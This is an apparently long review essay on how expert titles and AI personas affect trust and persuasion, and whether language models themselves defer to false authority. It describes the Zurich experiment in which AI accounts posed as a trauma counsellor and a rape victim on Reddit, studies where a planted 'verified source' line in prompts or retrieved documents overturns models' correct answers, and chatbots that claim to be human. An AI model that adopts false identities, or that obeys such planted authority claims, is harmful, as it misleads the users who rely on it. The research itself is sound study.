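Deference becomes bias when people trust a source more than its accuracy justifies. Suppose a dermatologist answers a certain kind of question correctly 90 times in 100, and her AI double does so 75 times in 100. A user who expects the double to be right 75 times in 100 is deferring to it without bias, but one who expects it to be right 90 times, as would be correct for the dermatologist, trusts it too much.

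By this standard, the Yale students did little wrong. Hovland and Weiss had falsely attributed articles on both sides of the submarine question to Oppenheimer, so his name was no guide to which side was right, but the students could not have known this. As far as they could tell, a leading nuclear physicist had given his opinion on nuclear propulsion, and it would have been foolish to ignore it.

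*The Einstein effect provides global evidence for scientific source credibility effects* (Hoogeveen and colleagues, 2022) may offer better evidence of real bias. The study showed 10,195 people in 24 countries obscure, meaningless statements attributed to either a scientist or a spiritual guru. In every country, people gave more credit to the scientist. Even this can be reasonable, because a person who cannot follow a physicist is usually right to assume that the physicist means something. *Proximate and ultimate causes of supernatural beliefs* connects this habit with what Dan Sperber called the "guru effect", in which followers find a guru's incomprehensible remarks meaningful and think more highly of the guru as a result. The habit is easy to exploit, and a chatbot playing Einstein can generate such remarks in large numbers.

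The remedy depends on whether people are deceived or biased. If they weigh credentials sensibly but the credentials are false, the solution is to remove them. If they know the doctor is simulated and still trust it as they would a real one, telling them again that it is software will achieve little. Experiments that deceive everyone about the source cannot separate these possibilities, and the more direct evidence comes from experiments that label AI-written text as an expert's.

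### Why AI might make the bias worse

AI has made it easier to claim a false title. A human impostor needs forged certificates and risks prosecution, whereas the operator of a chatbot only has to type "You are a board-certified psychiatrist" into a prompt. Hovland and Weiss incidentally showed that a plausible title can be enough to earn trust. Some of their sources were fictitious, probably including the New England Journal of Biology and Medicine, which 95 per cent of the students rated trustworthy, the highest rating of the eight sources in the experiment.

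Impostors also used to give themselves away under questioning. Someone who has memorised a few medical phrases will struggle when a patient asks about a rare side effect. A language model answers every follow-up in fluent medical language, whether or not the answer is correct. Fluency is a fair sign of knowledge in people, because learning to talk like a cardiologist for an hour takes almost as much training as becoming one. Users who sensibly question the persona may therefore come to trust it more without having better reason to.

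The double is also available at any time. A patient who sees a specialist twice a year has months to compare the specialist's advice with other people's, but the double will answer at four in the morning, when the patient is tired and unlikely to think hard. In most experiments people met the source once, and its influence faded within weeks. A subscription service reminds people of the source with every message, and one experiment from 1953, included in the analysis by Kumkale and colleagues, suggests that a reminder can prevent this fading. After three weeks the source effect had fallen from 0.35 to almost nothing among people who were not reminded of the speaker, but it was 0.75 among those who were.

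Some of these features could also reduce the bias. A person who can question a double for hours has more chances to notice its mistakes, and a second opinion from another chatbot is easy to get. People may also trust titles less when any chatbot can claim one, though real psychiatrists who practise online would then face the general distrust that Dennett predicted.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

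The most notorious test of AI persuasion under false identities took place on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's mind, the poster awards it a "delta".

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich answered 1,061 of these posts from AI-run accounts without telling anyone. Their software wrote 16 candidate replies to each post, and a language model picked the winner in a knockout tournament. A researcher reviewed the comments for harmful content. *Can AI Change Your View?*, the team's summary of its findings, describes three conditions, to which the software assigned posts at random:

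- In the generic condition, the models saw only the post.
- In the personalised condition, they also received guesses about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had made from the person's posting history.
- In the "community aligned" condition, the replies came from a model fine-tuned on comments that had won deltas in the past.

The researchers discarded posts that had since been deleted, which left 478. Personalised replies won a delta 18.0 per cent of the time, generic replies 16.8 per cent, community-aligned replies 9.0 per cent and human commenters 2.7 per cent. The personalised replies had a higher success rate than 98 per cent of the forum's expert users, meaning active commenters who had already earned at least 30 deltas.

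Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* reports the moderators' finding that some of the accounts posed as a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, a rape victim and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The counsellor claimed a professional credential, while the other two claimed the authority of personal experience, which readers are even less able to check.

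The experiment cannot show whether these identities caused the high success rate. The researchers varied what the models knew about the reader and how one of them was trained, but not who the models claimed to be, so no group of posters received the same arguments without the biography. Their summary does not mention the invented identities or compare the replies that used them with the rest. The AI replies may instead have done well because each was the best of 16, or because the models argue well.

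The other comparisons are also imprecise. Many people comment on Reddit to pass the time and may not be trying hard to persuade, though the result for expert users partly addresses this concern. More than half of the posts dropped out of the analysis. A delta records only what someone was willing to concede in public that day, and no one checked whether the change lasted.

The forum's users had not agreed to take part, and its rules forbid AI-generated comments. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Others worried that it would harm the forum, which depends on members believing they are arguing with people. One reader of Retraction Watch asked whether an AI's "single Black parent" reflected real single Black parents or a mixture of stereotypes and falsehoods. The researchers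 apologised for breaking the rules but argued that disclosure would have made the study unworkable and that the subject was important enough to justify going ahead. According to the moderators, the university gave the principal investigator a formal warning but described the risks as minimal.

### Language models defer to titles too

People increasingly have AI agents read for them, so someone who claims a false title may have to persuade an agent first. Several experiments from 2026 suggest that this is often easy.

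Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, gave 11 language models multiple-choice questions in mathematics, law and medicine. After each question they added a line saying that a certain person "thinks the answer is" a particular option, and they varied the person's rank. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 54 per cent of a set of medical exam questions correctly without an endorsement. Its score fell to 52 per cent when a first-year medical student endorsed a wrong answer, 51 per cent when a third-year student did, 45 per cent when a chief resident did and 19 per cent when a board-certified physician did. The model also became more confident in its answers when the physician was wrong. Models designed to reason at length before answering were about as susceptible as the others.

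As with the Yale students, some of this trust is reasonable. Physicians know more than first-year students, and when the physician endorsed the right answer, the same model's score rose to 92 per cent. Some of the other models scored higher when a junior person endorsed a wrong answer than when nobody endorsed any answer, so their unaided scores are an unreliable baseline. Still, accuracy generally fell as the rank of the mistaken endorser rose.

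*Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026) offers clearer evidence of bias because it looks at questions the models had already answered correctly. Kumar and Chopra asked eight models trivia questions, then asked them again with a note reading "According to the verified source, the answer is", followed by a wrong answer. In seven of the eight, this note overturned between 45 and 88 per cent of the correct answers. A less confidently worded note overturned fewer. The exception was Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, so models do not inevitably defer this much.

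Most of the models accepted a wrong answer less often when a user claiming to be "a domain expert" proposed it than when a source endorsed it. AI companies already train models not to agree with users just to please them, and Kumar and Chopra asked whether such training would also reduce deference to sources. They found one pattern in the models' internal activity linked to endorsement by a source and another linked to endorsement by the user. In three families of models, suppressing the source pattern reduced agreement with wrong sources by 64 to 78 percentage points, while suppressing the user pattern reduced it by 11 at most. A model trained to disagree with users when they are wrong may therefore still accept what it reads on any web page that claims to be verified. Kumar and Chopra did not test whether models could still learn from correct sources when the source pattern was suppressed.

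An academic title alone seems to have less influence than the word "verified". *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) presented models with conflicting information from different sources. All the models preferred information with a named source to information without one, but most favoured people with academic titles only slightly.

### When an agent chooses what the user reads

Suppose someone asks an agent whether magnesium helps with sleep, and the agent reads thirty pages and writes a three-sentence summary. One of the pages carries the name of Dr Helen Marsh, the invented psychologist from earlier, and the agent gives that page extra weight because of her title. If the user had found the page themselves, they might have wondered who Dr Marsh was and looked her up. But the summary is written in a neutral voice and doesn't mention her, so the user doesn't know to check who she is.

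No experiment has followed this whole chain from a false title to a misled user. Kumar and Chopra placed their false endorsements inside a retrieved document, but did not test an agent carrying out a task with live search results. The evidence that agents choose information partly by its source is better. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Gummadi, Gupta and Ravichander, 2026) tested twelve models on selecting information for users and found that several had strong, predictable preferences for particular sources.

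*Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) measured how such preferences can harm the user. Twelve models acted as agents and searched for items in three domains. When an item from a favoured source met one fewer of the user's requirements than an item from a disfavoured source, the agents still chose the favoured source's item about two-thirds of the time. They almost never chose the disfavoured source's item when it was the one that met fewer requirements. Relabelling an item with a favoured source made them choose it more often. The sources in this experiment were websites and services, so the results are only indirect evidence about doctors and professors.

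In the same experiments, hiding the source weakened the agents' preference, as did supplying missing information about the items or telling the agents to set aside their preconceptions. But hiding every source would be a poor rule for medical questions, where a real doctor's name is worth knowing. An agent could instead check whether the doctor exists before giving her title any weight, and tell the user whose advice it relied on.

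## The view that naming a speaker helps people think critically

Suppose a woman has saved $2,000 for a piano and asks a chatbot whether she should give the money to a malaria charity instead. One chatbot answers, "You should probably give it to the charity." Another answers, "A utilitarian such as Peter Singer would say you should give it to the charity, because the suffering it would prevent far outweighs the pleasure you would get from the piano." Both give the same advice, but the second presents it as Singer's conclusion from a particular moral theory, so she can question whether he is right. With the first, she may assume that any sensible person would say the same.

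Singer's name also helps her check the chatbot's argument against his writing. In his 1972 essay "Famine, Affluence, and Morality", Singer argues that people should prevent bad things from happening whenever they can do so without giving up anything of comparable moral importance. But he also offers a weaker principle, which lets them stop once they would have to give up something morally significant. A serious musician might argue that a piano is morally significant. The chatbot left out the weaker principle, but she can find it by reading the essay.

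She can also find Singer's opponents, such as the philosopher Bernard Williams, who objected that utilitarianism requires people to abandon the projects that give their lives meaning whenever doing so would do more good overall. She can test Singer's reasoning on other cases, asking whether it rules out holidays and restaurant meals as well as the piano. If she were told only "You should probably give it to the charity", she would have no stated principle to test.

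This argument works best for questions on which informed people disagree. If someone asked how malaria spreads, an answer beginning "According to one biologist" would make a settled fact look like an opinion. The argument also works better when a chatbot reports a person's view than when it speaks as that person, because the persona doesn't remind the reader that the chatbot is only estimating what that person thinks.

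People can also resist a speaker without thinking critically. The Yale students who saw Pravda's name on the submarine article resisted the same arguments that persuaded their classmates. Dismissing an argument on hearing the word "utilitarian" takes no more thought than agreeing with it on hearing the name "Singer". A fair test of this view would therefore measure whether people examine the reasons more closely, rather than whether they agree less.

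### What philosophers miss in a neutral assistant

Some support comes from *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools* (Ye, Moore and colleagues, 2024), which reports interviews with 21 professional philosophers at 14 American universities about how they work and whether language models help. Those with little experience of chatbots tried GPT-4 during the interview. None of the 21 thought the models could reliably help with the serious part of their thinking, and the words they used for them included "bland", "anodyne" and "cowardly". The models laid out every side of a question without judging between them, and they apologised and changed their answer when a philosopher objected. The philosophers found colleagues and books more useful because these offered a position and defended it.

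Ye and colleagues suggest several roles that a better chatbot might play. The one closest to a persona is the "Respondent", which holds a particular set of beliefs and reacts to the user's ideas from that standpoint. A philosopher could use it to find out how opponents are likely to misread an argument. If a chatbot with repugnant political views agreed with the argument, the philosopher might want to state more carefully what does not follow from it. Unlike an impression of somebody, the Respondent would remember earlier conversations and change its mind only for good reasons.

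The interviews suggest that a definite position gives people something to argue against, though the position doesn't need a famous name. But they are limited evidence, because the philosophers were describing models from 2024 or earlier and saying what they thought would help, and nobody then measured whether it did. The philosophers also have years of practice at disagreeing with confident people. Someone without that practice might adopt a firm opinion instead of challenging it.

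### Chatbots as role-players

A neutral assistant may itself be a kind of persona. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argue that it helps to think of every chatbot as playing a character. In most commercial products, that character is a friendly, knowledgeable assistant. The company creates it partly with a prompt, as it would create a simulated Kant.

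This explains some odd behaviour without treating the software as a person. Suppose a model's training data ends before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup, and the chatbot names France as the champions. On this account, it is producing what a well-informed person would have said after the 2018 tournament, not lying or expressing a sincere belief. Shanahan and colleagues conclude that there is no "true authentic voice" beneath the characters.

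A supporter of critical distance can argue that if the assistant is a character too, the piano buyer who receives the unattributed answer is also listening to a part that a company wrote. This is easy to forget when the part has no name, while "Singer" at least looks like a part. The argument goes further than Shanahan and colleagues, who wanted people to describe chatbots without mistaking them for humans but did not recommend named personas as a remedy.

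Their account also gives users a reason to be wary of a simulated Singer. They describe a game of twenty questions in which the chatbot is supposed to think of an object. A human player would choose one and stick to it, but the chatbot produces answers that fit its earlier ones. If the user regenerates the final answer, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well. Similarly, a simulated Singer may have no settled view about pianos. A user can discover this by asking the question several times, but any single answer will sound like a conviction.

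### Learning from make-believe

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, thinks people can learn from a chatbot's output through make-believe, so they may be able to learn from the simulated Singer even if it is only a character. His starting point is similar to that of the LessWrong essay on testimony, which stressed how much readers lose when nobody vouches for a sentence. Most theories of meaning require a speaker who intends to communicate or who follows the conventions of a language. Chatbots do neither, so he considers their output literally meaningless.

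Mallory borrows his account of make-believe from the philosopher Kendall Walton. When children agree that the floor is lava, the carpet becomes a prop, and facts about the carpet determine what the players should imagine. Mallory treats a chatbot's text as a prop too, with users imagining that a character has said it. Some games of make-believe also teach people about the real world. A person who is told that Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot pictures a boot and then finds the town on a map. A pocket calculator doesn't understand arithmetic, but people "ask" it for a sum and rely on its "answer" because its output reliably matches the right answer.

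Mallory applies this to ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, was alarmed when his secretary, who had watched him write it, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it. Weizenbaum called this delusional thinking. Mallory thinks it more likely that she knew perfectly well what the program was and wanted privacy for the same reason people dislike being watched while they cry at a play.

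If Mallory is right, people can get something useful from talking to a simulated Singer without believing anything false. They can assess its argument about the piano for themselves, but any personal experience it describes is evidence only if the real Singer had it. Mallory offers no general test of when to trust a chatbot, because he thinks that depends on how each system works and what data it uses.

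He also accepts that some users are deluded. Even people who know they are pretending may not think critically. Theatre audiences know that an actor is playing Hamlet, but few people check what he says about Denmark. Fictionalism therefore shows that people can keep a critical distance, but not how often or for how long they do.

### A striking worker in a Copenhagen museum

Museums have a practical interest in this question because visitors tend to take what a museum tells them as fact. *Using a Large Language Model as Design Material for an Interactive Museum Installation* (Engstrøm and Løvlie, 2025) describes a project with the Workers Museum in Copenhagen, where visitors were walking past a group of mannequins dressed as nineteenth-century strikers. The researchers used ChatGPT to give the mannequins voices. When a tester asked a mannequin a question, a researcher typed it into a laptop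 and played the reply aloud.

In the first round, ten people, including two museum staff, tested three invented characters, all of them strikers. All three drew on the museum's historical material. When a question went beyond it, "Lars" gave a stock refusal and "Jørgen" steered back to a topic he could discuss, while "Erik" had no instructions for such cases. The researchers found no factual errors in the answers to 108 questions, but ten replies broke the instructions, and the characters sometimes said information came from the museum's material when it did not. Most testers preferred Erik. Lars could not even name his favourite food and soon frustrated the museum staff, although they had arrived worried about misinformation.

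Because testers kept asking personal questions, Engstrøm and Løvlie then created "Mads", who answered as the hero of a historical novel, and "Jens", who worked from factual articles. Three 14-year-old girls tried both and liked hearing personal stories, but they could not clearly say how the two differed, partly because Jens also made up a family life.

Løvlie (2026) proposed the link to critical distance afterwards, in *If These Walls Could Talk*. Visitors who know they are hearing a character from a novel may not take its statements as the museum's own. If a chatbot playing Pelle, from Martin Andersen Nexø's *Pelle the Conqueror*, declared a love of sushi, Løvlie thinks this would do less harm than the same mistake in the museum's official voice. He also imagines giving Pelle, a striker, opponents such as a factory owner and a police officer, whose accounts would conflict like those of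 the witnesses in the film *Rashomon*.

Neither work measured whether visitors became more critical, and Løvlie gives reasons to doubt that they would. In one of his earlier projects, many art museum visitors trusted an unreliable emotion-detection system over their own memory of their feelings. In another, software labelled a picture of open-heart surgery a guitar, and users either missed such mistakes or gave the software the benefit of the doubt. Those systems were presented as instruments, so presenting one as a fictional character might work better, but this is a guess.

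Designers also have less freedom to invent details for a chatbot of a real person than for a fictional character. The National Gallery of Denmark limited its chatbot of the sculptor Anne Marie Carl-Nielsen to curated sources so that it would say nothing false. Løvlie recounts that it had no answer to most of the questions visitors might ask, including what she had loved or hated, and the museum printed cards with questions it could answer. If the chatbot invented a favourite food, as Pelle can without misinforming anyone, it would be making a false claim about a real woman.

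### Absent people in a student assembly

Fulay and Roy (2025), in *The Empty Chair*, used personas to bring missing viewpoints into a group. The title refers to a therapy technique in which an empty chair stands for an absent person. Fulay and Roy tested their tool at a three-day assembly where 19 students discussed how their university should cut its carbon emissions. The participants were all student volunteers who already cared about the environment, so the assembly lacked university staff, local business owners and people with little interest in the subject.

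The students spent half an hour in small groups, drafting questions for a panel of experts, while the tool transcribed their discussion. The tool then used the transcript to invent three people whom the students had overlooked, each with a life story. At least one had to care little about sustainability. The students chose one of the three and read what that person disagreed with and thought was missing.

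One persona, Tony, owned a small business. A student remarked that Tony was not indifferent to climate change but "can't afford to care about it". Some groups then added questions about the cost to small businesses to their lists for the panel, though they rejected most of the questions the tool had written, often because they were too general. In a survey, the students strongly agreed that the tool had started discussion of missing perspectives. Their average empathy for people who disagreed with them on sustainability also rose, from 4.8 before the assembly to 5.5 after the session. Fulay and Roy do not credit the tool with this change, because the students had also spent the day in other discussions and there was no comparison group.

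The students disagreed about whether the personas were worth having. Some said the life stories made an abstract concern feel like a real person's problem. One thought the tool should simply "bring up missing points", because Tony, who was invented, could give the false impression that small-business owners had been heard. The assembly did not try a plain list of overlooked points, which would have been the natural comparison. Nor did Fulay and Roy ask any business owners whether Tony spoke for them. Students also could not check Tony's views against published work, as they could have done with a report of Singer's.

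### Two advisers instead of one

A larger experiment tested whether people judge claims better after hearing two opposing advisers than after hearing one. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 Americans, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged whether claims were true, such as whether homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical masks. They answered, discussed the claim with one or two AI advisers over three rounds, and answered again. In some sessions, two advisers argued opposite sides. In the others, a single adviser argued for a randomly chosen side, so it was right about half the time.

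Accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent with two advisers and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent with one. Most of the difference came from participants with mainstream beliefs, who finished at 71.1 per cent after a debate and 55.9 per cent after hearing a single adviser. Among sceptical participants, the gap was under five points and could easily be due to chance.

The debates helped mainly by keeping participants from abandoning correct answers. When a single adviser argued against a correct answer, participants gave it up about half the time, whereas in a debate one side defended it. Among participants with mainstream beliefs, people switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9 per cent of single-adviser sessions, compared with 8.6 per cent of debates.

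The debaters had no names or biographies, so this benefit came from hearing both sides, not from naming the speakers. The experiment also did not test a single neutral assistant presenting both sides, which might have done as well as two speakers.

The museum's strikers were invented or came from a novel, and the software made up the assembly's absent stakeholders. None of the three studies tested what happens when a chatbot attributes a view to a real person. Researchers could test this by showing people either a sound argument or one with a planted flaw, and presenting it with no source, as what a utilitarian would say, or as what Singer would say. If a name encourages critical thinking, more people should notice the flaw when Singer is named. If it only makes people suspicious, they should be less persuaded by the sound argument too.

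### Choosing a persona that agrees

Few people will consult a philosopher they dislike. The piano buyer might skip Singer and ask a simulated Nietzsche, expecting him to favor music, and then feel that a great philosopher had approved the purchase. Psychologists distinguish two habits that would lead her to do this. In a 2024 review of the research, *Generative Echo Chamber?* defines selective exposure as a systematic preference for information that fits one's existing views, and confirmation bias as seeking out such information or giving it more weight. It also notes that some researchers think selective exposure is less common than the theory suggests, and that some people actively look for other perspectives.

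*PersonaFlow* (2024), which describes a system that gives researchers feedback from simulated experts, offers some evidence of these habits. Users tended to pick experts with backgrounds like their own, or to edit the experts' profiles to match, and they trusted experts more when the advice fitted their own experience. They also favoured experts who seemed authoritative, and some rewrote the profiles to make them seem more so. Users who do this are unlikely to be judging the advice very critically.

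The COVID-19 experiment suggests that an adviser who agrees with people can keep them from correcting their mistakes. When participants with mainstream beliefs started with a wrong answer, they corrected themselves in only 9 per cent of sessions if their single adviser defended it, compared with about 43 per cent if they heard a debate. These participants had not chosen their adviser, and people who had might be even less likely to correct themselves.

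A defender of named personas can reply that an unnamed assistant that flatters its users has the same fault, and that users are less likely to notice it. Someone who has consulted a Nietzsche persona at least knows that other philosophers exist and can ask for one. The chatbot could also introduce an opponent without being asked, so that choosing one speaker leads to a debate.

*Perspectra* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for this reply. In the study, 18 people drafted research proposals with the help of several simulated experts, once in an ordinary group chat and once in a forum. Forum users could call on particular experts, start side discussions, and ask how a chosen expert would argue if they disagreed. They could also see a map of which posts supported or rebutted others. When using the forum, people did more analysis and evaluation, revised their proposals more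 often and improved them more. But both versions used simulated experts, so the gain came from some part of the forum's design rather than from the personas themselves.

Adding opposing speakers may also help less than expected. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Experience*, compared a debate among several AI personas with a search system that retrieved material from two opposing sides, and tracked people's eyes as they read about controversial topics. When they reanalysed all their data in 2025, they found that the personas did not significantly increase attention to opposing views or move people away from their earlier beliefs. The debate did seem to protect somewhat against bias from people's individual habits of thought. Turning the two sides into characters may therefore add little for a reader who already has both in front of her. The piano buyer who has asked only Nietzsche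 has seen just one side, so she would gain more from a chatbot that showed her Singer's answer without waiting for her to ask.

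## The view that arguments persuade and the stated speaker hardly matters

On this view, people may notice the name on an argument, but they are persuaded by the argument itself. Suppose someone deletes Singer's name from the chatbot's answer about the piano and changes nothing else. The buyer still reads that the suffering the malaria charity would prevent far outweighs the pleasure she would get from the piano. If that reason is good enough to change her mind, it should do so whether it comes from Singer, an anonymous chatbot or a leaflet.

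On this view, people may trust a philosopher more than a chatbot and pay extra for the philosopher's double, but this preference has little effect on what they believe once they have read the argument. If so, the sleep specialist's name does little to make her double's recommendation of magnesium more persuasive, and removing the name would do little to protect anyone. Anyone worried about the double's influence would do better to examine what it says about magnesium.

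If this view is right, changing the stated speaker of a message will barely affect how much it persuades people, while rewriting the message and keeping the same speaker can affect it a lot. Researchers have tested both predictions, mostly on political opinions.

### Policy messages from a numbered expert

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues asked 1,601 Americans how much they agreed with one of four policy claims, for example that colleges should pay their athletes salaries. Everyone who rated the same claim then read the same short argument for it, which GPT-4o had written and the researchers had corrected for factual errors. One group was told that an "expert AI model" wrote the argument, another that a "policy expert" did, and a third was told nothing about the author.

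Agreement rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 0 to 100 scale. It rose by 9.44 points with the AI label, 10.73 with the human label and 9.35 with no label. Most people believed the label they saw (94.6 per cent in the AI group and 89.3 per cent in the human group). The labels also made no significant difference to how accurate people thought the message was or how willing they were to share it.

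After adjusting for people's starting views, the human expert's advantage over the AI was 1.04 points, with a margin of error from −0.80 to 2.89. The true advantage could be zero, or more than a quarter of the message's total effect. When the researchers left out people who had not believed the labels, the estimate rose to 1.82 points, just short of statistical significance. Older participants were also about 3 points less persuaded when the message was labeled as coming from an AI rather than a human. So the experiment rules out a large label effect for people in general, but not a small one.

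Gallegos and colleagues deliberately chose policies on which few people had firm views, and the older experiments found the largest source effects on issues like these. But those experiments usually compared a trusted source with a distrusted one, while both labels in this study described the source as an expert.

The researchers had also told GPT-4o to cite expert sources and quote a real expert, so the message on geoengineering (large-scale intervention in the climate) quoted the climate scientist Alan Robock, and the one on athletes' pay quoted the basketball analyst Jay Bilas. Even readers who saw no label knew that Robock or Bilas agreed. The experiment therefore shows that the author's identity matters little when the text already cites an authority, but it does not show how persuasive the arguments would be without one.

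### Chatbots that claim to be human

People might care more about who is speaking when they are in a conversation with the speaker. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, tested this with a chatbot that argued for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. The study had 5,198 participants in four groups. Two groups talked to the chatbot, which presented itself as an AI to one group and as another human participant to the other. A third group watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the case, and the fourth watched an unrelated video.

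Compared with the unrelated video, the chatbots raised support by 0.363 points on a five-point scale, and the teacher raised it by 0.349. The estimated difference between the chatbot that claimed to be human and the one that was openly an AI was 0.00 points, with a margin of error of about 0.065. Claiming to be human could therefore have changed the chatbot's effect by at most about 18 per cent. Five weeks later, the chatbots' effect had fallen to 0.206 points, and the difference between them was still only 0.018.

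This is stronger evidence than the policy messages provide, but it doesn't test the effect of claiming expertise, because "another human participant" has no special authority on immigration. The two chatbots also followed separate prompts and wrote their replies during the conversation, so their arguments may have differed as well as their stated identities.

Boissin and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing the effect of authority in an experiment with 955 people. They had the same language model argue against participants' conspiracy beliefs, but described it as either an AI tool or a human expert. The model reduced those beliefs even when participants thought it was a human expert. Chen and colleagues cite the experiment as further evidence that such labels have a minimal effect.

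### Moral advice from a chatbot or a philosopher

Moral questions look like a harder case for this view, since people say they would rather take moral advice from a human. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) reports an early test, run three weeks after ChatGPT's release in 2022. Each participant judged one of two versions of the trolley problem, which asks whether to sacrifice one person to save five from a runaway trolley, either by switching it to another track or by pushing a large stranger off a bridge to stop it. Before answering, participants read advice for or against the sacrifice. ChatGPT had written all of it, but the researchers credited half to "a moral advisor".

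The advice changed people's judgments in both versions, and in the bridge version it reversed the majority view. In the switch version, it had about the same effect whether it was attributed to ChatGPT or to a moral adviser. In the bridge version, it seemed to have more influence when attributed to the moral adviser, by a margin that would arise by chance about 5 times in 100 if the label made no difference. Krügel and colleagues treat the two effects as almost the same, but the bridge result is weak support for the view that labels don't matter.

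The researchers recruited 1,851 people and analysed only the 767 who could later say both who had advised them and what the advice was. Many of the others may not have been paying attention. But a label can hardly influence someone who doesn't notice it, and chatbot users may be no more attentive than people in a paid study.

Eighty per cent of participants said they would have made the same judgment without the advice. Yet the judgments they said they would have made still leaned towards whatever advice they had received. Users' reports of whether Hussey's name influenced them would probably be no more reliable.

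In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) used more ordinary problems. In one, a man has promised to sell his laptop to his uncle for $200 and then finds he could get $300 online. GPT-4o wrote advice for keeping the promise and advice for breaking it. The researchers credited the advice either to ChatGPT or to a persona, "Frederick Shields, who holds a PhD in philosophy".

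The 189 participants rated Shields's advice as more reliable than ChatGPT's (57.6 against 51.1 out of 100), but the label had no significant effect on how closely they followed the advice. People who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish, on a 100-point scale, than people who read generous advice. The published statistics imply a margin of error of about 11 points on the difference between the two advisers' influence. That is almost as large as the effect of the advice, so this experiment on its own could have missed a substantial label effect.

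In their next experiment, the researchers gave 490 people a much stronger reason to distrust the source. Participants first used a chatbot called AdviceAI, which had been instructed to be either helpful or useless. When one person asked the useless version how to handle teammates who weren't doing their share, it recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. AdviceAI then gave everyone sensible-sounding advice about a dilemma they had already answered. People who had seen it give useless advice moved towards the new advice about as much as people who had seen it give helpful advice. If a bad record that people have just seen firsthand makes so little difference, a title above the text might make little difference too.

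The pattern also appeared in a field study of military cadets, *Robots in the moral loop*. The cadets' median answer moved from 2 to 3 on a five-point scale after they heard advice to minimise the total number of deaths, whether the adviser was a human or a robot.

### GPT-4o and the Ethicist

Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher at New York University, answers readers' moral questions in the New York Times column The Ethicist. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared his advice with GPT-4o's. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and found GPT-4o's slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced.

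The raters did not know who had written what, so the comparison suggests that GPT-4o's advice can impress people without Appiah's name on it. It does not show that the advice was right or that it changed anyone's mind. Gary Marcus told Scientific American that such comparisons should be taken with "a grain of salt" because the column's questions are so hard.

Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, compared advice with and without source labels. They showed 642 people dilemmas from the column, using GPT-4 as the AI adviser. Before seeing any advice, people preferred a human expert to an AI such as ChatGPT in 72.6 per cent of choices. People who read both pieces of advice with the sources labelled preferred the human expert's in 53.2 per cent of choices, compared with 46.3 per cent without labels.

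Reading the advice made a difference of about 19 percentage points, and hiding its source added another 7. Part of the 19-point difference may come from the wording of the questions, since the first group said whom they would rather hear from and the others said which advice was more useful. Still, a name may matter more when people choose an adviser than when they judge the advice. Subscribers to Hussey's double have to choose it and pay before it has told them anything about their own love life.

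### Why facts persuade

If the speaker's label has little effect, something in the message must be persuading people. The leading explanation is *information density*, the number of checkable claims in a conversation. The main evidence comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which covers three experiments with 76,977 people in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues.

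The researchers gave the models one of eight prompts at random. They asked the models simply to be as persuasive as they could in the basic prompt, and to tell stories, appeal to the listener's moral values or supply facts and evidence in others. The prompt for facts worked best, moving opinion by 10.60 points on average, compared with 8.34 for the basic prompt. Across the eight prompts, each additional checkable claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. On that estimate, four more claims would make about as much difference as the gap between the human and AI labels on the policy messages. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point.

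*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested the explanation more directly by comparing AI with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, prepared in advance and earned bonuses for doing well. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a human or an AI. The AI still moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did, so it did not need a name or title to be more persuasive.

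The AI wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54. The researchers then made it write replies of about human length at human speed. Its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and it lost its advantage, doing exactly as well as debaters who had come back after eight hours of coaching. This is good evidence that the AI won through the volume of its output, although the restriction changed the length and speed of its messages as well as the number of checkable claims.

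It is less clear that people were weighing those facts. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that a large number of arguments may itself work as a cue. Someone who cannot assess 37 claims about housing policy may assume that a case with so much evidence must be sound. In the elaboration likelihood model, this would be the peripheral route, with the number of arguments serving as a cue in the way a famous name does elsewhere.

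The final experiment by Landes and colleagues supports this suspicion. They compared moral advice given with good reasons, absurd reasons or no reasons. Good reasons persuaded people no more than giving no reasons did, though absurd ones may have persuaded them less. The researchers conclude that people accept each piece of advice if it seems good enough. Perhaps facts help more in politics, where an AI can tell people things they didn't know, than in a dilemma about an uncle's laptop. Even if the speaker hardly matters, people may not be following the better argument.

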